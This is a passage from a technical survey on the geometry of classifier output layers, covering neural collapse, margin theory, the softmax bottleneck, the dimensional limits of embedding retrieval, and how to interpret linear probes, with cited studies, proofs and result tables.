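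For a simplex, this distance is K/(K − 1). With d + 2 or more classes, it is at most 1, and it equals 1 exactly when all the vectors are at least 90 degrees apart. In that case, for any class vector x, the others all lie in the halfspace z·x ≤ 0, which is at distance 1 from x. The upper limit holds because, by Radon's theorem, the vectors can be split into two groups whose hulls meet. If the hulls meet at the origin, the hull of the group without x contains the origin, which is at distance 1 from x. If they meet only elsewhere, some vector is less than 1 from the hull of the rest.

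The extra classes reduce the distance very little. In 512 dimensions, it is 1.002 for 513 classes and exactly 1 for any number from 514 to 1,024. Many arrangements reach a distance of 1, and which of them is best depends on the scale of the scores. For six classes in four dimensions, the best arrangement is a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite vectors when the scale is large, and two triangles in perpendicular planes when it is small.

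Language models are far outside this range, because every entry in the vocabulary is a class. As the number of classes grows in a fixed dimension, the optimal vectors spread evenly over the sphere. If the vectors can vary in length, some classes may never receive the highest score for any input.

The output weights also depend on the vectors used to represent the labels. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) analyzes networks that minimize the squared difference between the scores and a label vector, which usually has a 1 for the correct class and 0s elsewhere. With these usual vectors and a weak penalty on the biases, the class means form a simplex around the origin. As the penalty grows, they approach perpendicular vectors of equal length, which become a simplex when their average is subtracted. Each class shrinks to a point whatever the label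 vectors are, but rotating the label vectors rotates the output weights without moving the class means, so the weights no longer line up with the means.

The task can also favor a shape other than a simplex. In addition modulo 97, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and returns the remainder of their sum after division by 97. A simplex for the 97 classes would occupy 96 dimensions, but trained networks place the class weight vectors around a circle in two dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) attributes this to a trade-off between the loss and the penalty on the weights. For vectors of length 1, the circle increases the cross-entropy by about 0.24 but reduces the nuclear norm of the weight matrix (the sum of its singular values) from 96.5 to 13.9. The circle therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty once the penalty coefficient exceeds about 0.003.

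That threshold is hard to apply to a trained network because, at the scale used in the calculation, the correct class gets a probability of only 2.8 percent with the simplex and 2.2 percent with the circle. Neighboring classes on the circle are less than four degrees apart, so confident predictions require much larger weights. The scaling argument is more useful. At a fixed scale, the saving in the penalty grows in proportion to the number of classes, while the extra loss stays bounded.

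Tan and colleagues also explain how the output layer can constrain representations in the rest of the network. The gradient of the loss with respect to the representation h is Σp_jw_j − w_c, a linear combination of the output weight vectors. Once these vectors lie in a plane, the loss can move representations only along that plane, and weight decay shrinks their components outside it.

### Margins in deep networks

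The explanation of collapse relies on penalties. Without penalties, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves the weights of a linear model toward the maximum-margin direction if the data are separable. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended part of this result to deep networks.

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. A plain ReLU network without biases has this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Let θ be the vector of all the weights and f(x) the output. The normalized margin is the smallest value of

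y f(x) / ‖θ‖^L

over the training set. Dividing by ‖θ‖^L prevents the network from increasing the margin just by scaling up its weights. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous. This excludes biases and ordinary skip connections, which add a term that does not scale in the same way.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do.
- At some point in training, the total loss falls below a threshold, which is log 2 for the logistic loss. Any misclassified example would contribute at least log 2 by itself, so every training example is then classified correctly.
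- The steps of gradient descent are infinitely small. For small finite steps, the proof needs a smooth network, which excludes ReLU.

From that point on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the true normalized margin shrinks to zero as the weights grow. Every limiting direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. These conditions guarantee the maximum margin for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, where training may settle on a margin well below the maximum.

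In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, the normalized margin kept growing for 10,000 epochs, even in networks with biases, which the theorem does not cover. The margin reached about 0.0012 when the step size grew as the loss fell, but only about 0.00018 with a fixed step size. After longer training, an image also had to change more before the network misclassified it.

### New images and new tasks

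Collapse on the training set is not evidence that a network will classify new data well. Zhu and colleagues found that representations collapse even when the training labels are random, and a network trained on such labels can only guess on new images. Accuracy doesn't require collapse either. Hui and colleagues note that networks trained for less than one pass through a huge data set do not collapse but can perform as well as networks that fit their training data perfectly.

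In the original experiments, accuracy on test images rose in 18 of 21 cases and fell in three between the point of zero training error and the end of training. Longer training can also widen the margin, so this correlation doesn't show that collapse caused the gains.

Researchers disagree about whether test representations collapse. AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), by members of the original team, reports that they do, but much more slowly than training representations. Hui and colleagues found that the spread within test classes stayed well above zero in every setting they tried. They argue that complete collapse onto the correct points is implausible, because even a network trained on ten images would then have to classify new images as well as possible. When they trained ResNet18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, larger training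 sets gave tighter classes on test images but looser ones on training images.

Collapse can discard information that other tasks need. If a network learns to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and maps every image to one of two points, no classifier using those representations can exceed 20 percent accuracy on the original ten classes. Hui and colleagues tested a milder version by training ResNet18 to distinguish animals from vehicles and then retraining it to recognize eight specific classes. Accuracy after retraining was lower when the representations had collapsed more in the first stage.

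Koromilas and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. They froze trained networks and fitted a new linear classifier for each of eight other image tasks:

| Training method | Dimensions of class means (ideal 99) | Squared distance within classes (ideal 0) | ImageNet accuracy | Average score on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 57.1 | 1.05 | 75.4% | 67.0 |
| Fixed simplex | 94.8 | 0.61 | 75.4% | 54.6 |
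| NONL | 99.0 | 0.06 | 76.5% | 70.7 |

The two geometric measures come from training on CIFAR-100. NONL came closest to collapse and transferred best, but the fixed simplex also came closer to collapse than cross-entropy did and transferred far worse. The degree of collapse alone therefore does not predict transfer. The fixed-simplex method also replaces cross-entropy with another loss, so the fixed weights may not have caused its poor score.

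The two sets of results are compatible if the outcome depends on which distinctions the new task needs. Training on many detailed classes leaves many directions in which new categories can differ, while training on two broad classes leaves only one. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed representations may work poorly when a new task divides the original classes more finely. Earlier layers may retain more of the detail needed for such a task. In a preliminary experiment on MNIST, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed soonest and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least.

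## Limits of scoring by a dot product

A language model picks its next token (a word or part of one) with a linear output layer, which gives each token the score w·h, where h is the final representation and w is the token's weight vector. Embedding search works the same way. A network turns every document into a vector v in advance, turns each query into a vector u when it arrives, and returns the documents with the highest u·v. In both cases, a vector of d numbers has to rank far more than d candidates. Language models have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and embeddings with at most a few thousand dimensions have to rank millions or billions of documents. The earlier layers only determine h or u, so they can't produce an answer that no value of h or u gives.

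### Classes that can never win

Suppose an output layer has two inputs, no biases and five classes, with weight vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.1, 0.1). For h = (a, b), the first four scores are a, −a, b and −b, so their maximum is the larger of |a| and |b|. The fifth score is 0.1(a + b), which is at most a fifth of that maximum. The fifth class therefore never has the highest score, except at h = 0, where all five classes tie.

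The reason is that its weight vector lies in the convex hull of the others:

(0.1, 0.1) = 0.3(1, 0) + 0.2(−1, 0) + 0.3(0, 1) + 0.2(0, −1).

If the weight vector of one of five classes is a weighted average of the other four, its score for any input vector h is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If a class's weight vector lies outside the convex hull of the others, a hyperplane separates it from them, and an h perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing toward the class's side, gives the class the highest score.

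Several changes would let the fifth class win. Lengthening its vector to (1, 1) makes it win at h = (1, 1), by 2 to 1. Giving it a bias of 1 makes it win near the origin. Adding a third dimension in which only this class has a nonzero weight also works. If all the weight vectors are different but have the same length, every class can win, because each has the highest score when h equals its own weight vector.

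In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for tokens that cannot score highest for any hidden vector h. For each token, their fast test starts with h equal to the token's own weight vector. If another token scores higher, the test reflects h across the boundary between the two and tries again, up to 2,500 times. A linear program decides the remaining cases. In the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, every token could score highest. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could not, and all 13 came from one family with 512 dimensions. Nearly all of these tokens were single characters or garbled text, and only two were word stems.

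Classes that can never score highest are rare in high dimensions. Grivas and colleagues expect none among 10,000 random weight vectors once there are more than about 30 dimensions. Dot-product scoring restricts the full ranking of classes more than it restricts which class can come first. For example, four classes in two dimensions can appear in only 12 of their 24 possible orders. This doesn't affect a model used only to pick the top token.

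### Impossible combinations of labels

The restriction matters more when an input can have several labels at once. A multi-label classifier usually gives each of its n labels a separate hyperplane and assigns every label with a positive score. If the classifier has no biases, Cover's formula gives the number of label combinations it can produce. For example, with three labels in two dimensions, it can produce six of the eight combinations.

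*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) studied a system that assigns hospital notes up to 80 codes each from a set of 8,921 diagnosis and procedure codes. An output layer that scores codes by dot products in 50 dimensions can produce about 10¹³¹ combinations, but there are about 10¹⁹⁷ ways to choose 80 codes. Most of those choices would never occur in a hospital, so the paper used linear programs to check whether trained layers could produce the combinations in the test data. Some were impossible with 200 dimensions, and many more were impossible with fewer, including the combination for a note with only seven codes. Data sets of medical abstracts and photographs showed the same pattern. Above 200 dimensions, every test combination was possible, but this doesn't guarantee that new combinations will be.

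A different choice of weights does give a guarantee. If no input has more than k labels, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of labels. Place the labels at angles t₁, …, tₙ around a circle and give label i the weight vector

(1, cos tᵢ, sin tᵢ, …, cos ktᵢ, sin ktᵢ).

Label i's score is then the value at tᵢ of a sum of waves whose coefficients are the coordinates of h. Such a sum can change sign at any 2k chosen angles. The k active labels form at most k blocks around the circle, which require at most 2k sign changes, so some h gives positive scores to exactly those labels. For the hospital codes, 161 dimensions are enough.

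However, the regions become very thin as labels are added, so it is hard for a network to place h in the right one. Grivas and colleagues therefore added ordinary trainable dimensions, which widen the regions and keep the guarantee. The combined layer was as accurate as the usual layer with up to 50% fewer trainable parameters.

### The softmax bottleneck

A language model also has to get the probabilities right. In 2018, Zhilin Yang and colleagues described a limit on the probabilities a model can produce, which they called the softmax bottleneck. The log probability of a token is its score w·h minus a number shared by all tokens in that context. If the scores are put in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token, the table has rank at most d. Subtracting a constant from each row to get the log probabilities adds at most 1 to the rank. If the true table of log probabilities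 has rank higher than d + 1, no network with this output layer can match it. With one dimension and three tokens, for example, log(p₁/p₂) and log(p₂/p₃) must have the same ratio in every context. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) restates the theorem and notes that it applies however expressive the earlier layers are.

Matching every probability exactly is a strict requirement. A weaker one is to give any single token a probability as close to 1 as desired, and Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough for this. One way is to place the weight vectors around a circle, point h at the desired token's vector and make h very long. With 131,072 tokens, however, neighboring scores are so close that h would need a length of several billion. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) extends the question to contexts in which k tokens are equally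 likely. Representing all such cases takes 2k dimensions. For a vocabulary of size V, using on the order of k log(V/k) dimensions makes the predictions robust to small errors in h.

Real text seems to fit within the rank limit. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) counted which tokens follow about 84,000 contexts and approximated the resulting distributions with scores of rank 2,560, the dimension of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The approximation was far closer to the observed distributions than the trained model was, so the rank limit did not cause most of the model's error for these contexts. But training covers about 300 billion predictions, and it is unknown whether the low rank persists in larger samples.

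Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does more harm during training. The loss produces a gradient with one number per vocabulary token, but the earlier layers receive only d numbers. In GPT-2, Llama 3 and three other model families, 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's length is lost in this step. To test the effect, they trained eight models with the same 4,096-dimensional transformer but output layers of different ranks, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss with only a sixteenth of the training data.

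In theory, a model with 576 dimensions can easily represent an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. In one experiment, such a model learned this language when the vocabulary was small. With 131,072 tokens, it failed at every learning rate tried, although each token appeared in the data about 300 times.

The lost part of the gradient is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes changes in the scores that no small change in h could produce. The rank experiment restricts both the gradient and what the model can express. Murugan (*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, 2026) separated the two effects by reducing only the rank of the gradient sent to the earlier layers, leaving the scores and the output layer's own updates alone. This raised the validation loss of small language models, so restricting the gradient severely enough is harmful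 by itself. Murugan notes that the experiments do not show that the ordinary output layer is restrictive enough to do harm. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) still lists both bottlenecks as limitations of the standard design.

### Retrieving every set of k documents

In a search engine, the answer is a set of documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions are needed if every set of k among n documents must be the right answer to some query. They require all vectors to have length 1 and every relevant document to outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ, where γ is the margin. Then

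d ≥ ln(n choose k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

The proof shows that the query vectors must be far apart, so a small space has no room for them:

1. Take two different sets S and T, with queries u and u′. Choose a document with vector v that is only in S, and one with vector v′ that is only in T.
2. The margin gives u·(v − v′) ≥ 2γ and u′·(v′ − v) ≥ 2γ. Adding these gives (u − u′)·(v − v′) ≥ 4γ.
3. The length of v − v′ is at most 2, so the length of u − u′ is at least 2γ.
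4. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit in a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows as the radius to the power d, so there are at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ queries. There must be one for each of the (n choose k) sets, which gives the bound.

For a million documents and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for k = 2, 52 for k = 10, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. Web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, so Weller and colleagues conclude that the larger requirements can already exceed what is practical.

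The figures for k = 100 and k = 1,000 are misleading because a margin of 0.1 is impossible at those values of k in any number of dimensions. The gap 2γ cannot exceed the distance between the average relevant vector and the average irrelevant one. When n is much larger than k, that distance is at most about 1/√k for a typical set, so γ is at most about 1/(2√k). This is 0.05 for k = 100 and 0.016 for k = 1,000. With these margins, the formula gives 335 and about 1,900 dimensions.

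The authors also ran an experiment without any language. They treated the query and document vectors as free variables and optimized them directly for k = 2, adding documents until the optimizer could no longer retrieve every pair. It managed up to about 36 documents in 10 dimensions, 120 in 20 and 626 in 45. A cubic curve fits the results closely:

n = −10.5 + 4.03d + 0.052d² + 0.0037d³.

The curve extrapolates to about 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions and 250 million at 4,096. Weller and colleagues treat these figures as a best case because a real model must also compute its vectors from text. But the largest dimension they tested was 45, and the curve describes results from one optimizer with one loss function.

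### The LIMIT test

To test real systems, Weller and colleagues built a data set called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Every query has two right answers, drawn from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 pairs, enough to give each query a different pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 people's documents.

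| System | Answers found in the top 100 of 50,000 | Answers found in the top 2 of 46 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promptriever, one vector, 4,096 dimensions | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM, one vector, 4,096 dimensions | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding, one vector, 3,072 dimensions | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding, one vector, 4,096 dimensions | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| ModernColBERT, several vectors | 54.8% | 83.5% |
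| BM25, word matching | 93.6% | 97.8% |

BM25 does well because it in effect gives each word its own dimension. Replacing the words in the documents with synonyms lowered its score by almost 90 percent, to below that of most single-vector models, and lowered Qwen3's by 39 percent.

The single-vector models fail even though they have enough dimensions for the task. Free vectors can retrieve every pair of the 46 documents in 12 dimensions, and a thirteenth dimension is enough to rank the other 49,954 documents below those 46. Single-vector scores mostly rise with dimension, which suggests that trained models use their dimensions inefficiently. Unfamiliar subject matter doesn't explain the failure either, since training a model on similar questions about other things raised the share of correct answers in its top ten to only 2.8 percent. Training it on the test questions raised that share to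 over 98 percent, even with 32 dimensions.

### How many dimensions are enough

Weller's theorem states how many dimensions are necessary, but not how many are sufficient. Embedding search often works well in practice. DPR, for example, searches about 20 million passages with 768 dimensions. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) try to explain this success in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*

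If any positive margin is acceptable, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents. The construction is similar to the one for labels, but uses a polynomial of degree 2k instead of the waves. For pairs among a million documents, its guaranteed margin is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which is far smaller than the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic.

Bangachev and colleagues proved that on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient for a margin of order 1/√k, which is the best possible. For k = 10, going from a million to a billion documents multiplies this number of dimensions by only 1.6. Real search engines need even fewer dimensions, because most sets of k documents don't answer any sensible query.

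The idea behind the upper bound is to start with a good arrangement in very many dimensions and project it at random into fewer:

1. For a given set of relevant documents, reverse the sign of every irrelevant document's vector. A query with margin m, measured from a threshold of zero, exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least m. This follows from the nearest-point argument for convex hulls.
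2. The projection therefore only has to preserve the lengths of these averages. A plain average of T of the vectors, with repeats allowed, comes within 1/√T of any weighted average, so it is enough to preserve the plain averages with T of order 1/m².
3. There are at most (2n)ᵀ plain averages, however many queries there are. A random projection can approximately preserve the lengths of M vectors in a number of dimensions of order log M, which here is of order (log n)/m². With m of order 1/√k, this is k log n.

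A sharper argument replaces log n with log(n/k).

The cubic curve is therefore not a law of geometry. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with free vectors and compared two losses, InfoNCE and the sigmoid loss. InfoNCE applies a softmax to the scores of all documents. In the form that Weller's team used, the loss depends on the combined probability of the relevant documents, so one of them with a very high score can bring it close to zero even if another ranks too low. Bangachev's team used a form that depends on the probability of each relevant document separately. When a query has two relevant documents, they have to share the probability, so the loss can't fall below an average of log 2 per relevant document. If their scores differ, the loss grows without limit as the scores are scaled up. The sigmoid loss applies the logistic loss to each query-document pair separately, so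 raising the score of one relevant document doesn't increase the loss for another. Once the total loss over all pairs is below log 2, every pair is on the right side of the threshold.

For k = 2 and up to 240 documents, training with the sigmoid loss produced a positive margin in close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. InfoNCE needed more dimensions as documents were added, as in the original experiment, and its margins were smaller. Results for k = 3 were similar. These results do not show that sigmoid training would improve a real search engine. Weller and colleagues report that developers of text embeddings almost never use sigmoid losses because they perform worse, although such losses are common in models that match images with text.

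The gap between what is possible and what training finds is large in several of these cases:

| Task | Dimensions that are enough in theory | Result of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat any one of 131,072 tokens | 2 | Failed with 576 |
| Assign up to 80 of 8,921 codes | 161 | Some real combinations impossible with 200 |
| Retrieve any pair of 120 documents | 5 | InfoNCE needed about 20 |
| Retrieve the pairs in the small version of LIMIT | 12 or fewer | At most 54% of answers in the top two, with 4,096 |

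The theoretical figures for tokens and pairs allow margins too small to be useful, so there is no reason to expect training to reach them. For the small version of LIMIT, however, an ordinary optimizer did find the 12-dimensional solution when it could move the vectors freely.

### Alternatives and their costs

One alternative is to store several vectors per document. ColBERT, the best-known design, stores one for each token. It matches each query token to the most similar token in the document and adds up these similarities. A document of 100 tokens then needs about 100 vectors instead of one. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that a later version compresses the vectors enough to make storage competitive with single-vector systems.

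A network can also read the query and the document together and score the pair directly, which removes the bottleneck of fitting each text into its own vector. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries of the small version of LIMIT in one prompt, answered every query correctly. But the network can't process documents in advance, so Shah and colleagues consider joint scoring infeasible as the first stage of a large search. On LIMIT's full version, it would take 50,000 passes through the network per query. Engineers therefore use joint scoring to reorder the top results of a faster system, so it can't recover documents that system missed. With Promptriever as the first stage and a cutoff of 100 documents, 81 percent of LIMIT's right answers would never reach the network.

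For language models, Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes. The network computes several representations for each context, applies a softmax to each and averages the probabilities. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the scores, so the table of log probabilities can have a much higher rank. The method takes more computation because each softmax needs its own scores for the whole vocabulary. Godey and Artzi add that a mixture does not remove the gradient bottleneck, since all feedback to the earlier layers must still pass through a single d-dimensional vector.

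## Linear probes and the case for linear readouts

A linear probe is a linear classifier that someone trains on the representations of a finished network while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers use probes to find out where in a network a property of the input becomes easy to read, to compare pretrained networks, and to build cheap detectors. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect inputs and label each one for the property, such as whether a statement is true.
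2. Run the inputs through the network and record the representation at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, on some of the recorded vectors and measure its accuracy on the rest.
4. Repeat for the other layers.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio made the method popular in 2016, when they probed image classifiers for the classes the networks had learned to recognize. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from the first layer to the last, although the training loss applies directly only to the output. In *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), Jin, Yu and colleagues trained probes at every layer of nine language models, using nine data sets. On Cities, a set of true and false statements about which country a city is in, accuracy rose sharply in the lower layers and came close to perfect. On StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning,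 accuracy did not reliably exceed 70 percent at any depth. Jin and colleagues conclude that models grasp simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers.

That is a conclusion about the models, but the accuracy depends on the probe as well. A more flexible probe might score higher at an earlier layer, so the choice of a linear one needs a defense. The usual defense has three premises:

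- A linear classifier is too weak to compute the property itself, so high accuracy must be the network's work.
- The next layer also starts with a linear map, so a linear probe reads what the network can read.
- People can inspect the probe's weights to see where the network keeps the information.

### How much a linear probe can learn by itself

XOR is the strongest example for the first premise. No linear probe on the two raw inputs can compute XOR, so if a probe succeeds at a later layer, the layers in between must have computed it. But linear classifiers become more powerful with more dimensions, and representations have hundreds or thousands.

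John Hewitt and Percy Liang measured this power in 2019 with control tasks. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred. Hewitt and Liang invented these tags after ELMo was trained, so a probe could predict them only by memorizing which word had which tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

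| ELMo layer | Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Second | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Second | One hidden layer | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

A linear probe that gets 71 percent of random tags right is weak only in comparison with a more expressive probe. On ELMo's first layer, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random tags. The control also changes the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech, but the second gives higher selectivity, so some of the first layer's advantage may come from making word identity easier to read.

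Linearity is only one way to limit a probe. Hewitt and Liang also made nonlinear probes more selective by using fewer hidden units or a stronger penalty on the weights.

### Information depends on the reader

In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to any limit on a probe's complexity. If the aim is to estimate how much information a representation contains about a property, a probe's performance gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore advised researchers to use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex.

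They also pointed out a consequence that makes the aim itself look doubtful. A representation is a function of the sentence, so it cannot contain more information about a property than the sentence does. If the network gives different sentences different vectors, every layer contains exactly as much of this information as the raw text, and an ideal probe would find no difference between the layers and the text.

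The reply is that information is useful to a classifier only if the classifier can extract it. Yilun Xu and colleagues formalized this in 2020. They defined the usable information for a family of classifiers as the lowest average log loss the family can achieve without the input, minus the lowest it can achieve with the input. For XOR with all four corners equally likely, the label has one bit of entropy and the inputs determine it. Logistic regression on x₁ and x₂ cannot achieve a lower average log loss than assigning each class a probability of 1/2, because the loss is convex and its gradient is zero at w = 0 and b = 0. The usable information is therefore zero bits. Adding the coordinate x₁x₂ makes the classes separable and raises the usable information to one bit, although the inputs already determine x₁x₂.

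Computation can therefore create usable information, and people who probe successive layers usually want to detect this. But the result depends on the family of probes as well as the representation, so researchers have to justify their choice of family.

### What the next layer can read

For the output layer, the justification is complete, because the reader there is linear by construction. For earlier layers the second premise is only half true. A unit in the next layer computes an activation function of w·h + b, so one unit can isolate a property that a hyperplane separates. But a layer has many units, and the layer after it can combine them. If h contains two binary features x₁ and x₂, then

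ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

equals their XOR. A linear probe on h would find no trace of the XOR, yet the network needs only two units and a weighted sum to use it. Transformers also combine information from many tokens through attention, while a probe on a single token's representation cannot.

A probe can also detect information that the next layer doesn't use. Suppose the next layer's matrix sends some direction u to zero. Moving h along u then has no effect on that layer, but a probe with its weights along u may still be very accurate. In networks with skip connections, a later layer might use u, so examining one matrix is not enough to show that the whole network ignores it.

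Many papers bridge this gap by assuming that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens that justify linear methods this way. Even if the assumption is true, a probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels. In one network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached at most 75 percent accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent.

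### Reading the weights

Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging, that the weights of a decoder do not show where a signal is. Two measurements are enough to see why. Let the signal s be +1 or −1, let n be independent noise with variance 1, and suppose that

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n.

Suppose x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal and n is noise. The decoder x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly, with weights (1, −1). The second measurement contains no signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first's because it cancels the noise. A measurement that does contain the signal can also get no weight. If x₁ = s and x₂ = s + n, the best decoder has weights (1, 0).

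Haufe's remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements. In the first example, this matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The product is (1, 0), which correctly points to the first measurement alone. In the second example, the product is (1, 1). For two classes and a classifier fitted by least squares, the product always points along the difference between the class averages.

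The direction that locates the signal can be a poor classifier. In the first example, the weights (1, −1) classify every point correctly. The class averages differ only in x₁, but a threshold on x₁ alone is wrong whenever the noise pushes x₁ across it, which happens 16 percent of the time if n is Gaussian.

Language models show a similar trade-off. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token's representation in six models, using six data sets. Their RAPTOR probe is logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of w. They chose the penalty's strength on validation data. To test how stable each probe's direction is, they trained the probe 20 times, leaving out 20 percent of the training data each time, and measured the average cosine between the resulting directions.

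| Direction | Average accuracy | Average cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between class averages | 82.7% | 0.99 |
| Logistic regression, preset penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty (RAPTOR) | 86.6% | 0.90 |

The accuracies are averages over all six models, at the layer that did best on validation data. The cosines are medians over model and data set, and come from only three of the models. The difference between class averages hardly changes when examples are left out, but it classifies least accurately. With the default penalty, the weights depend noticeably on which examples are in the training set, so an interpretation of individual weights may reflect only that sample.

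Gao and colleagues explain the instability with an idealized Gaussian model in which w has a part of length α along the true direction and a perpendicular part of length σ that comes from the sample. The cosine between probes trained on separate samples is about α²/(α² + σ²). If the two parts are equally long, each probe is 45 degrees from the true direction and the probes are about 60 degrees from each other.

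### Readable information that the model may not use

An accurate probe at some layer shows that a classifier with access to labels can distinguish true from false there. Jin and colleagues write that the model itself can, but the model may contain the information without using it.

Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy tested this in 2021 by training models on tasks for which a linguistic property was useless. Probes could still predict the property from the models' representations, in part because the pretrained word vectors already contained it. In the same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the directions in BERT's representations that linear classifiers could use to predict a property. They then measured how much the language model's word predictions deteriorated. The original probe's accuracy did not predict the size of the deterioration.

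A steering experiment by Gao and colleagues makes the gap visible. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a representation while the model runs. They add just enough of w/‖w‖ to bring the probe's probability to 0.9999, which corresponds to a score of 9.21. If the current score is g and below the target, the amount is

(9.21 − g)/‖w‖.

This reached the target in 100 percent of cases, as expected, because the formula solves for the probe's own score. Steering also influenced the text, but only slightly. In a separate evaluation with neutral prompts about movies, another language model rated how strongly the output expressed the intended sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 1.74 without steering and 2.88 with it, counting only the 160 of 300 cases in which every output was valid.

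### Why separable activations are weak evidence

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the training representations are linearly separable. They trained a linear SVM on each combination of six data sets and 28 layers, with a very large penalty for errors. The SVMs found a perfect separator in 152 of the 168 combinations, and the perceptron algorithm succeeded in 144. They call the result a diagnostic rather than a certificate, because some runs did not converge. But a hyperplane that makes no training errors proves separability however it was found, so this caution matters only for the other 16 combinations, which a linear program could have settled.

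How to interpret the 152 successes depends on the number of examples per dimension. The paper does not name the model used in this test, but two of the models in the study have 28 layers: Gemma-7B, with 3,072 dimensions, and Qwen2.5-7B, with 3,584. Two of the data sets, Cities and Common, come from Jin and colleagues, whose versions contain 1,496 and 6,000 statements. The accuracies that Gao and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of 300 and 1,200 statements, about a fifth of each total. With 60 percent of the data used for training, Cities has about 900 training examples and Common has about 3,600.

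For Cities, there are more dimensions than examples, so barring coincidences every labelling is separable. Common has more examples than Gemma has dimensions, but far fewer than twice as many, so by Cover's formula random labels would almost certainly be separable, even with the validation examples added. Both data sets would therefore probably have passed just as often with random labels.

Cities and Common differ much more in probe accuracy on new statements than in the number of separable layers. With the two 28-layer models, the probes reach about 99 percent accuracy on Cities but only about 73 percent on Common, while 26 of 28 layers are separable for Cities and 24 of 28 for Common. A lack of dimensions cannot explain the two layers where Cities is not separable. The solver may have stopped too early, or the cause may be that every statement ends with the same period token, whose representation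 in the lowest layers does not yet contain much information about the rest of the sentence.

The sample sizes for the other four data sets are harder to establish. The paper's February 2026 version gives the same counts for Coinflip and HateEval that the current version gives for Sarcasm and HateXplain, so it is unclear which data two of the six rows describe. Shuffling the labels is a simple control that would avoid most of these difficulties. If the representations are still separable with shuffled labels, their separability is not evidence about the property.

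### Linear evaluation of pretrained models

Computer vision researchers also use linear probes to evaluate pretraining methods. They train a network without labels, freeze it, fit a linear classifier to its representations of ImageNet images and report the accuracy. This takes little compute and leaves little room for tuning, but it can rank methods wrongly.

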